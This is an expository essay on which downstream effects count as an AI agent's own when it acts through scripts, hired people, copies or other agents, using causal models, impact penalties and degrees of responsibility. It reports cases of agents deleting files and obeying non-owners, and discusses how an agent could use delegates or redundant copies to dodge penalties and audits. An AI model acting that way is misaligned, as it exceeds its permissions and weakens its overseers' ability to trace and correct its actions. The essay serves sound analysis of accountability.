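# Which downstream effects count as an AI agent's own: tools, hired people, copies and other AI systems

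## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out actions, over many steps, towards a goal someone has given it. Most current agents consist of a large language model with access to tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, though researchers disagree about what exactly makes something an agent. An agent can write programs, pay people and start other AI systems, so many of its effects come about through another thing, person or system. These are its *downstream effects*. A *delegate* is anyone or anything to which the agent hands part of its task. Which downstream effects count as the agent's own matters to the engineers who train agents, the courts that deal with the damage, and anyone who gives an agent an instruction and wants to know what the instruction covers.

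Take a server that several teams at a company share. The disk is nearly full, and an operator tells an AI agent to free some space and not to delete other teams' data. The next morning another team's archive is gone. It could have gone in four ways:

1. The agent wrote a clean-up script, and the script deleted the archive.
2. The agent hired a freelancer online and sent a written brief, and the freelancer deleted the archive.
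3. The agent launched a copy of itself (another running instance of the same model), and the copy deleted the archive.
4. The agent asked another company's AI agent for help, and that agent deleted the archive.

Nearly everyone will say that the agent deleted the archive if it used a script to do it. The case is harder if it hired a freelancer, because a person read the brief and could have stopped to ask whose folder it was. If the agent used a copy of itself, it isn't obvious that there is a second party at all. Another company's agent is hard to classify because it resembles both a tool and a contractor.

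The question is hard partly because of the verbs used in instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that "kill" implies causing a death. "Delete" similarly implies causing data to be lost. But philosophers dispute whether everyone who causes a death has killed. So an operator who writes "do not delete other teams' data" has clearly forbidden the agent to delete it with a script, but has arguably left open whether the agent may do something that leads a freelancer to delete it.

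People's reactions vary with the route, as far as anyone has measured them. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to read short stories about hacked bank accounts and rate each party's causal role from 0 to 100. When a user only asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the AI scored 80 and the user 42. The experimenters then swapped the roles, which comes close to the freelancer route. When the AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack, the AI's score fell to the mid-twenties and the person's rose above 90. When the AI told the person to hack, the AI scored in the mid-fifties and the person in the low eighties. The wording of the brief therefore seems to matter a good deal, so "find me some space" and "clear out this folder" leave the agent in different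 positions.

In another version, a language model worked out the hacking plan and directed a separate software component to carry it out. The planner scored 69 and the component 78. An AI that chose the harmful means scored higher when it instructed software than when it instructed a person, although the two scores come from different participants and somewhat different stories. None of the stories involved a copy or another company's agent, so we can only guess about those two routes.

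In several of these stories, participants tended to assign responsibility to whoever acted last. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives a contrasting case, borrowed from the philosopher Nyholm. An adult takes a child along to rob a bank. The child walks in with the gun while the adult supervises, ready to give orders if necessary. Hardly anyone would put most of the responsibility on the child.

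### Delegation in current products

AI agents can already delegate work to copies of themselves. OpenAI offers developers a test feature in which a "root" model starts and directs *subagents*, which are AI systems that another AI system creates or starts in order to delegate part of its work. The subagents use the same model and tools as the root. By default, up to three can be active at once, and the developer can raise that number. The feature has no fixed limit on the total number of subagents or the number of layers below the root.

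According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Claude decides when to hand over a task based on a short description of each available subagent. Subagents can start their own subagents, down to a set depth. A "fork" reuses the parent conversation's prompt and has exactly the same tools as the parent. Subagents run on the parent's model unless another is chosen, so the typical subagent is also a copy.

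Coding agents also lose files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of those 207, 39% involved deletion and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so these percentages don't show how often agents have accidents.

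### Cause, blame and liability

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks interacting with a group of agents that had email accounts and command-line access. One agent wrecked its owner's mail setup at the request of someone who was not its owner. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lay with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the software framework, or the company that trained the model. They remark that psychologists, philosophers and lawyers would each be answering a different question. "Responsible" has several meanings, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

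*Causal responsibility* means having contributed causally to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) deliberately set a low bar, requiring only that a party be a cause of the outcome, not the most important one. The usual check is the *but-for test*, the dominant legal test for cause in fact in English-speaking countries. Under this test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the archive would still be there had the agent never sent the brief, then sending the brief was a cause of the loss.

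A *structural causal model* turns that "would have" into a calculation. It consists of variables and of equations that state how each variable depends on others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces the method with a forest fire, and the freelancer route is simpler still. It needs three variables:

- B is 1 if the agent sends the brief, and 0 if it doesn't.
- F is 1 if the freelancer runs the delete command, and 0 otherwise.
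- D is 1 if the archive is gone by morning, and 0 otherwise.

The equations are F = B and D = F. Each works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. To find out what would have happened without the brief, we set B to 0, ignoring whatever determined it in reality, and leave the equations for F and D unchanged. F and D are then both 0, so the archive survives and the brief passes the but-for test.

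If an automatic clean-up job, C, was also due to purge the archive that night, the last equation becomes D = max(F, C), so D is 1 if either F or C is 1. When C is 1, setting B to 0 no longer saves the archive. Under the but-for test, neither the agent nor the freelancer who typed the command then counts as a cause of the loss. This result is hard to accept, and more refined definitions of cause and numerical degrees of responsibility help with such cases.

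Halpern stresses that there is not necessarily one right model, and that the choice of variables limits which causes anyone can find. A modeller who leaves out the administrator who gave the agent delete rights over everybody's folders cannot find that the administrator was a cause. The model also doesn't specify where the agent ends. If the freelancer is replaced with a script, a copy or an outside agent that does as it is told, the equations stay the same, so the but-for test gives the same answer on all four routes. If people judge the routes differently, the difference must come from something outside the model. Carro and Lagnado's data fit this. In the story where the AI told a person to hack, participants thought the loss would have been about as likely without the AI as without the person, but still rated the person a much stronger cause.

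*Blame* is fault for an outcome, and it depends on what a party knew or should have expected. In Halpern's example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. Only one marksman causes the death, but all ten are equally to blame. In the archive case, suppose somebody had mislabelled the other team's folder as temporary files. The agent that named the folder in its brief would be as much a cause as before, but much less to blame if it had no reason to doubt the label.

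Whether an AI system can be at fault in the full moral sense is disputed. Porter and colleagues assume that it cannot, reasoning that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish four levels of involvement, from lowest to highest: merely causing an outcome, as when somebody has a seizure and crashes a car into a bank; intending the act; being able to give one's reasons for it; and grasping why it is right or wrong. They doubt that AI agents will reach the top level soon. The parts of blame that bear on delegation are what information an agent had and what it should have expected given that information, and we can ask about both without settling these questions.

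*Liability* is a legal duty to answer for a harm. A party can be liable without being at fault, or even without having contributed to the harm. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs, for example, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, makes the general point that vicarious responsibility requires no causal contribution. Since no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, liability for the deleted archive will fall on a human being or a company, whichever route the deletion took. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that company policy did not allow, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, but a Canadian tribunal made it pay.

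### Baselines and impact penalties

The fourth use of "responsible" is by people who design and instruct agents, who must decide in advance which effects a prohibition covers or which effects to penalize in training. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) proposes that a natural way to build a formal definition of responsibility into an AI system is to require the system to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. The agent's behaviour then depends heavily on how broad that definition is.

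Researchers have worked this out most fully for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. Such an agent follows a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for every situation the agent may meet. An *impact penalty* is a cost that designers subtract from the reward when the agent changes the world more than its task needs. In the version of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

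task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state),

where d measures how far apart the two states are and β is a number that sets how much the difference matters. The *baseline* is the imagined course of events with which the actual one is compared. It is only a measuring point: *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that research on side effects does not use it to judge how well an agent performs.

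The designers' choice of baseline determines which deletions count against the agent. If the baseline is the server as it stood when the agent started work, the other team's later deletion of its own archive widens the gap between the actual state and the baseline. The agent is penalized for that gap, so it has a reason to stop them. If the baseline is instead what the server would have looked like had the agent done nothing, the other team's own deletions appear in both the actual state and the baseline and cancel out. A deletion that the agent set off by any of the four routes still counts, because an idle agent would have produced no script, brief, copy or request.

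A third option compares the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This comparison can miss the effects of delegation. The agent sends the brief on Monday, and the freelancer deletes the archive on Wednesday. By Wednesday the freelancer is at work whatever the agent does next, so the deletion is already part of the baseline and the agent isn't penalized for it. Krakovna and colleagues noticed this problem with a vase that an agent puts on a conveyor belt and that breaks some steps later. Their remedy is to predict, when the agent acts, what will happen with the vase on the belt and without it, and to penalize the difference then. For the archive, that means predicting on Monday what the freelancer will do.

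*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing can also cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving an archive between disks may lose the archive.

Language-model agents are more often restricted by flat prohibitions than by numerical penalties. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested these agents for risky actions before release or added guards that block tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Such a guard could block the agent's own delete command but would probably allow an email to a freelancer.

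### Why one boundary need not fit all four uses

The *agent boundary* separates what counts as the agent from what counts as its environment. Drawing it once may not settle which effects are the agent's own in every case. For example, an agent might give a freelancer a clear and correct brief, and the freelancer might still delete an archive out of spite.

An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat should list the agent's decision to hire and the freelancer's access rights among the causes, and can include many others without harm. The freelancer is to blame, and the agent or its operator shares the blame only if there were warning signs. A court may still require the company to restore the other team's data because it let a stranger onto the server, even if nobody at the company meant or expected the loss.

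The designer's problem is different again, because a penalty works by changing what the agent does next time. Penalizing a person in the agent's place for the spiteful deletion would be unfair, but penalizing the agent might teach it to check references and grant narrower access rights. It might equally teach the agent to hire nobody, or to watch and restrict the people it does hire. Leaving the deletion out avoids those habits, but it lets the agent get something deleted without penalty by hiring a freelancer. Which error is worse depends on how well the agent can predict its delegates and how much the designer minds the agent controlling them, neither of which affects who should pay for the archive.

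## What makes something part of an agent

Engineers usually draw an agent's boundary where its actions come out. Causal modellers look for whatever would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Some philosophers count a tool as part of its user if the user relies on it much as people rely on their memories. These methods disagree about the deleted archive, which isn't surprising, because they weren't designed to decide who is responsible for it.

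### The interface convention

Reinforcement learning starts from an exchange of signals between an agent and its environment, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. An interface is a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, each with at least two members. A history is an alternating sequence of actions and observations. An agent is any function that takes a history ending in an observation and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment is any function that takes a history ending in an action and gives a probability for each possible next observation. So the agent is whatever emits the actions, and everything else is the environment.

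These definitions are symmetrical, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, as Abel and colleagues point out. Somebody therefore has to decide which signals are the actions before applying the definitions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the usual guide, which is that an agent perceives its environment through sensory input, such as a camera or a programming interface, and acts on it through physical or virtual actuators.

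For an agent built on a language model, it is natural to treat the text the model emits as the agent's actions and the text that comes back as its observations. All four routes to the deleted archive then look alike, because the running script, the freelancer, the copy and the other company's agent are all in the environment. If we take this view literally, the agent doesn't delete a file even when it types the delete command itself, because it only emits a line of text and the operating system removes the file.

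An engineer can also draw the interface around the whole product, including the software that runs scripts and starts subagents. The script and the copy are then inside the agent, while the freelancer and the other company's agent are outside. This boundary is closer to how people talk, but the definitions permit both choices.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines what depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can count the shrinking step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and many learning algorithms behave identically either way. But the optimal policy, its value and the Bellman error can differ. The Bellman error measures how badly an estimate of a situation's value fits the reward and the estimate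 one step later. The expected return of a fixed policy, measured from the usual starting conditions, stays the same.

One of Jiang's examples shows how the optimal policy can depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. In a game, the player's earlier moves set the chance of winning at the end, which is always at least one half. We can redescribe the ending as two hidden situations, A and B, each with its own winning button, where A occurs with the original chance of winning. A component makes A and B look the same. If that component is part of the environment, the agent can't tell A from B, so its best policy is to use the earlier moves to make A more likely and then always press A's button. If the component is part of the agent, the agent's input distinguishes A from B, so its best policy is to press the matching button, which wins every time regardless of the earlier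 moves.

Something similar could happen on the shared server. Suppose a filter removes the owners' names from directory listings before the model reads them. If the filter belongs to the environment, the agent can't see who owns a folder, and the best it can do is ask before deleting. If the filter belongs to the agent, the agent receives the names, and the best it can do is use them. Jiang draws no conclusions about responsibility, but people often judge an agent's conduct against what it could have done. Moving the boundary changes that standard, but it doesn't change how often the agent's actual policy destroys archives.

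### The causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls a system an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent by this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

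To test for this, they add a second layer to an ordinary causal model. Each variable gets a partner, its *mechanism*, which determines how that variable depends on the others. Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It has three variables:

- D is the direction the mouse chooses.
- X is the square where it ends up.
- U is 1 if it gets the cheese, and 0 otherwise.

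The causal graph is D → X → U. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30, so it chooses right. The procedure then has three steps:

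1. Change one mechanism at a time, let the mouse learn about the change, and see whether its rule for choosing changes. If the cheese is now on the right with probability only 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse switches to left. If we put the cheese back and make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time, it also switches. We draw an arrow to the mouse's rule from the cheese mechanism and another from the ice mechanism. We draw none in the other direction, because neither the ice nor the cheese adapts to the mouse.
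2. Separate what the mouse is after from what it uses to get there. If we arrange for the cheese to arrive regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. Nothing lies downstream of getting the cheese, so there is nothing similar to cut there, and the mouse keeps responding to the cheese mechanism. It stops only if its choice no longer affects where it goes. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that behaves in this way *terminal*.
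3. Label the variables. D is a decision because a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and U is a utility because a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents under five assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best choice available and that the experimenter can set each mechanism at will, with the agents' knowledge. An experimenter can't do all this with a freelancer, but we can still use the test as a thought experiment.

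Suppose an administrator changes the server so that deleted folders go to a recycling area on the same disk, and tells everyone involved that deleting the archive will no longer free any space. A plain script that contains the delete command will delete the archive anyway, so it fails the test. The copy would presumably leave the archive alone and look for something else to remove, so it passes. The freelancer and the other company's agent would probably pass too.

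The script fails the test on its own, but it can still be part of the agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. By the paper's definition, the thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent. Similarly, the script and the agent that wrote it pass the test together, because the agent would have written a different script for the altered server. Since any adapting was done by the agent, there is good reason to attribute the deletion carried out by the script to the agent.

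The copy may not pass the test, because Kenton and colleagues also hold that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has frozen it, since it no longer adapts. A copy of a language model normally runs on frozen weights, as does the original. It passes only if we count a change of plan after new information as a change of policy, rather than as the same policy receiving a different input. One reason to count it this way is that Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because we can tell them in words that the consequences have changed. But a programmer could also add a line to the script that stops it when deletion frees no space. The script would then adapt to this one change and hardly any other. The script and the copy may therefore differ only in how many kinds of change each can respond to.

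The test also doesn't reliably show whether the agent and its copy are one agent or two, because it can merge separate agents that have the same goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot with exactly the same utility, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They regard this as an error, which arises because the case breaks one of their assumptions. For the same reason, the test would merge an agent and a copy that both want free disk space, but it would also merge the agent with a freelancer who cared about nothing except free disk space.

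Splitting a system too finely causes a different error, which is to miss a goal that the parts pursue only together. In actor-critic learning, a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor picks an action the critic rates highly. The actor is optimized for high ratings and the critic for accurate predictions. Neither pursues the reward itself, but the two together do. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser graph with a single agent also describes the system correctly. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proved this by showing that interventions on the parts have matching results in the coarser model. An auditor who examines an agent and its delegates one at a time could likewise find that none of them was trying to get the archive deleted, even though the group as a whole was.

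Jørgensen and colleagues also have a result in the other direction, about non-trivial agents, which they define as agents whose behaviour differs in at least two sets of circumstances. If every part follows a fixed rule that no change elsewhere alters, as in a folder of plain scripts, the parts cannot add up to a non-trivial agent. The result assumes that the coarser description keeps every distinction in the information that the combined decision depends on.

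### The extended mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked where a person's mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Their answer, which philosophers now call the parity principle, was that if part of the world does something we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

"The Extended Mind" uses the example of Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to select the button, while turning it in one's head takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, so pressing the button is part of how they recognize a fit.

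Clark and Chalmers's best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art and walks to 53rd Street. A woman named Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have had a false belief.

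Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real thinking is portable, since we always have our brains with us but may leave our notebooks at home. They reply that what matters is whether the resource is reliably there when needed, and that brains are sometimes out of action too. But someone who is sure that a notebook entry is not a belief could use the parity comparison to conclude that the same entry wouldn't be one even if a surgeon implanted it.

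If reliable use is what makes a tool part of an agent, how the agent uses something matters more than what kind of thing it is. A clean-up script that the agent runs every night is part of the agent, but one that it downloads and runs once may not be. The copy is always available and does what the agent would have done, so it is easy to include. The other company's agent is outside if the agent consults it once and arguably inside if the agent calls it a thousand times a day. A freelancer hired for one job is outside, but one who is always on call and follows every brief exactly would have a fair claim to be inside. It would be strange for a person to become part of a machine by being dependable. To avoid this, we would have to add that the freelancer can refuse, but then the test would depend on the freelancer's power to choose, not on reliable use.

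An agent that keeps a file of notes between sessions is the case closest to Otto's. Suppose the notes wrongly list the other team's archive as temporary files. By Clark and Chalmers's reasoning, the agent believes the archive is temporary, so the mistake is the agent's own and not that of an outside source that misled it. Whether the agent is to blame depends on whether it should have checked.

Clark and Chalmers were writing about thinking and believing, though, not about acting. Otto looks up where to go in his notebook, but he does the walking himself. A delegate that finds the largest folder for an agent resembles the notebook, while one that deletes the folder is more like a hand. Showing that whatever an agent reliably acts through is part of the agent takes a further argument.

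### Whether agency depends on a frame

Perhaps the methods disagree because there is no fact about the boundary for them to find. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the observer has to bring. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They then argue that each of the four conditions needs a commitment from outside the system:

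1. A system has a boundary only once somebody has drawn one. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
2. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables are in the model. A wrecking ball knocks over a wall, and the wall is hardly the source of its own fall, but an observer needs a causal model to say so.
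3. We can describe any system as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as wanting 20 degrees, and a reward that is zero whatever happens is consistent with all behaviour. An observer needs some principle to pick out the meaningful goals.
4. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't adaptive if we regard it as one fixed function. This is the same ambiguity that made the copy's result insecure.

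A system is an agent only if it meets all these conditions, so they conclude that agency is also relative to a frame. They describe the argument as philosophical and offer no formal proof.

The second premise is well supported. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out what an agent really wants, the procedure will label the direct causes of that thing as the agent's goals. If the model leaves out a decision, the procedure will label that decision's direct effects as decisions. So a modeller who omits free disk space could conclude that the agent wanted the archive gone, and one who omits the agent's choice of what to write could conclude that the script made a decision.

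Measuring whether an action comes from within an agent requires first deciding what counts as inside it. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated creatures that catch or avoid falling blocks, then traced the causes of each movement back through the creature's small network for up to fifteen steps. Internal nodes made up a larger share of the immediate causes in creatures with one sensor than in creatures with two. But the researchers had fixed in advance which nodes were sensors and which were internal, so their analysis assumed a boundary.

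Support for the first premise comes from Jiang's list of quantities that change with the boundary. Abel and colleagues instead cite a separate proposition of Jiang's, which is about whether certain assumptions can be checked from data.

For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible choices of variables give different results in some cases, which doesn't imply that every result changes with the frame. Kenton and colleagues expect their method to classify humans reliably as agents, because humans usually change their behaviour once they know that its consequences have changed. The freelancer should therefore count as an agent in any frame someone might seriously use, whereas the script's status depends on whether the frame includes its author.

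### Conventional boundaries and responsibility

Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the observer's choices arbitrary. They show that more than one choice is possible, but not that all are equally good. Accountants decide by convention which subsidiaries to include in a company's accounts, but an auditor would still object if the company left out one it fully controlled.

Some boundaries also give better predictions than others. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, that voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with predicting no change, this cut the error by 95% when the countries used the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting rule and by 89% when the median vote won. When one randomly chosen citizen decided, the prediction was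 9% worse than predicting no change. The simulation is only a proof of concept, but it shows that "this group is an agent" can be a useful description of one group and a poor description of another. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame, though they leave the choice open.

Other researchers tie the boundary to stability or to practical need. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) describes an agent as a package that has become stable enough to support a distinction between inside and outside. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) says that explanation and law often need a boundary between a person's own motives and coercion or manipulation, even if that boundary is not a basic feature of reality. Anyone who moves the boundary has to justify the attribution again.

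So whoever attributes effects to an AI agent should choose the agent's boundary early and for a stated purpose. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the boundary between agent and environment as part of an experiment's specification, along with the scale of observation and the time horizon. An operator could likewise specify before deployment that the agent includes its scripts and any copies it starts. If the company could choose the boundary after the archive was lost, it would have a strong reason to leave the copy out. Training rules need the same care, because a penalty that covers subagents requires a definition of "subagent" that the training software can apply.

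Knowing what is part of an agent also only partly settles what the agent is responsible for. If the script is part of the agent, the deletion it carried out was the agent's own. The freelancer is clearly somebody else, but the agent may still be responsible for what the freelancer did, depending on what the agent caused, what it could foresee and how free the freelancer's choice was.

For delegates outside the boundary, the most useful idea comes from Kenton and colleagues, who propose adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something. Suppose the agent named the archive in its brief because this freelancer never asks questions, and would have written a script instead if the freelancer had been more careful. The agent is then adapting its choice of delegate to get the archive deleted. If it would have sent the same brief whether or not the freelancer was likely to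 touch the archive, this test gives no evidence that it was aiming at the deletion, though it may still have been careless.

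## Counterfactual dependence and degrees of responsibility

An agent may have done a great deal or very little to bring about what a delegate did, even when the delegate is clearly outside the agent. The but-for test answers only yes or no, and the answer is sometimes wrong. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to repair the test and then to replace the yes-or-no answer with a number between 0 and 1.

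### Where the but-for test fails

If each of two events was enough to cause an outcome, neither passes the but-for test, as the earlier clean-up example showed. In the standard example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn the forest. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that, for the same reason, it can turn out that nobody in a group is responsible if responsibility means having been able to prevent the outcome.

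A backup causes a similar problem even if it never acts. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses an example in which an assassin poisons a drink, and a second assassin would have done so if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, so by the but-for test the poisoner didn't cause the death, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

Engineers have good reasons to build both redundant causes and backups into AI systems. A system has redundant causes if it gives the same job to several subagents, and it has a backup if it starts a second subagent when the first fails. An investigator who applied the but-for test to each subagent separately could clear them all.

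### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed it to be applied in altered circumstances. The hard part is deciding which alterations to permit, because with no limits almost anything would count as a cause. Their 2005 version, as Halpern and Hitchcock present it, has three conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a *contingency*, meaning some setting of other variables, that meets two requirements. (a) Under the contingency, the outcome would not have happened without the act. (b) With the act, the outcome still happens under the contingency, even if we undo any part of the contingency or put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
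3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. "Dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.

The assassins' story can be moved to the shared server. Suppose an agent hires a freelancer and also sets a script to delete the archive at midnight if it is still there. The model has four variables:

- F is 1 if the freelancer deletes the archive, and 0 otherwise.
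- R is 1 if the script is ready to run, and 0 otherwise.
- S is 1 if the script deletes the archive, and 0 otherwise.
- D is 1 if the archive is gone by morning, and 0 otherwise.

The equations are S = (1 − F) × R and D = max(F, S). The freelancer deletes the archive in the evening while the script is ready, so F = 1, R = 1, S = 0 and D = 1.

If we set F to 0, then S becomes 1 and D stays 1, so the freelancer's deletion fails the but-for test. The Halpern-Pearl definition allows us to hold S at 0, its actual value. D is then 0 when F is 0 and 1 when F is 1, which satisfies both parts of condition 2. The freelancer's deletion and the loss both happened, and a cause consisting of a single variable cannot be made smaller, so the freelancer's deletion is an actual cause of the loss.

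R, the script's readiness, can matter only under a contingency in which F is 0, because while F is 1 the archive is lost whatever R is. When F is 0, D is 0 if R is 0 and 1 if R is 1, which satisfies part (a). But part (b) requires the archive to be lost even if we put S back to its actual value of 0. With F and S both 0, D is 0, so part (b) fails and the script's readiness is not a cause. This seems right, since the script never deleted anything.

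The agent's own decision is easier to judge. Let P be 1 if the agent decides to arrange both deletions, so that F = P and R = P. Setting P to 0 makes F, R, S and D all 0, so the decision passes the ordinary but-for test. That test misses the freelancer's contribution because of the backup, but it detects the agent's because the agent also arranged the backup.

Suppose one man loads a gun for a second man, who never fires it, and a third man shoots a prisoner with his own gun. Under Halpern and Pearl's first definition of causation, from 2001, loading the unused gun was a cause of the prisoner's death. Similarly, an agent that gave a freelancer delete rights would have been a cause of a deletion made by someone else, even if the freelancer never used those rights. The 2005 definition removes this result.

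Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further and allowed a contingency only to hold variables at their actual values. The match and the lightning are then each only part of a joint cause of the fire. All three versions agree that a but-for cause is a cause. They can disagree when one party's contribution is enough without the other's. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only A is a cause. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing. It is odd that B's status depends on A's options. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

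### Degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) extends the definition of cause to measure degrees of responsibility. An act's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the act. If the act isn't a cause, its degree is 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing any one vote would not change the winner. A voter's choice becomes decisive only if five others switch, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. The five people who voted for the loser have degree 0.

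Now suppose an agent launches three copies of itself, and all three send commands at the same moment, each enough on its own to delete the archive. Let L be 1 if the agent launches them, and let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be 1 if the respective copy sends its command. The equations are C₁ = C₂ = C₃ = L and D = max(C₁, C₂, C₃). Any one copy's command matters only if the other two copies send nothing. That takes two changes, so each command's degree of responsibility is 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. Setting L to 0 stops all three commands and saves the archive without any other changes, so the launch's degree is 1.

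An auditor who scored only the commands would therefore find nothing above 1/3, and with a hundred copies nothing above 1/100. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers want low scores like these in a fault-tolerant system, because no single failure is then critical. When the outcome is harmful, the same redundancy makes each copy look unimportant. The auditor also has to score the launch, which requires a record of it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows one agent's call to an outside service but not that another agent started the task. According to the same paper, how to trace who actually caused an outcome through a chain of delegation "remains largely open".

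The degree of responsibility also depends on which contingencies we accept. In the example with the midnight script, the freelancer's deletion has degree 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that the script deleted nothing. But we may think it unreasonable to imagine a working script that is ready to run but does nothing while the archive is still there. Then we must instead imagine that nobody set the script up, which is one change, and the freelancer's degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two numbers for a child who breaks a bottle with a stone just before a friend's stone would have hit it.

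Halpern calls the formula naive. Suppose one voter controls a block of eight votes, another controls a block of three, and both back the winner. If the blocks can't be split, only the larger one is a cause of the victory. If they can, the smaller block gets degree 1/2, and it would still get 1/2 if it had one vote and the larger block had a thousand. He mentions several alternatives, including using 1/2ᵏ, giving variables different weights, and counting how many different changes would make an act decisive. The last would lower the smaller block's degree to 3/8. He cites some experiments that suggest people assign responsibility by something like Chockler and Halpern's method, but later work suggests they also consider how many ways an act could become decisive.

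### Degree of blame

We calculate the degree of responsibility as if we knew all the relevant facts, but an agent has to decide before it knows how things will turn out. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before it acted. For each situation the agent thought possible, we multiply the act's degree of responsibility by the probability the agent gave that situation, then add up the results.

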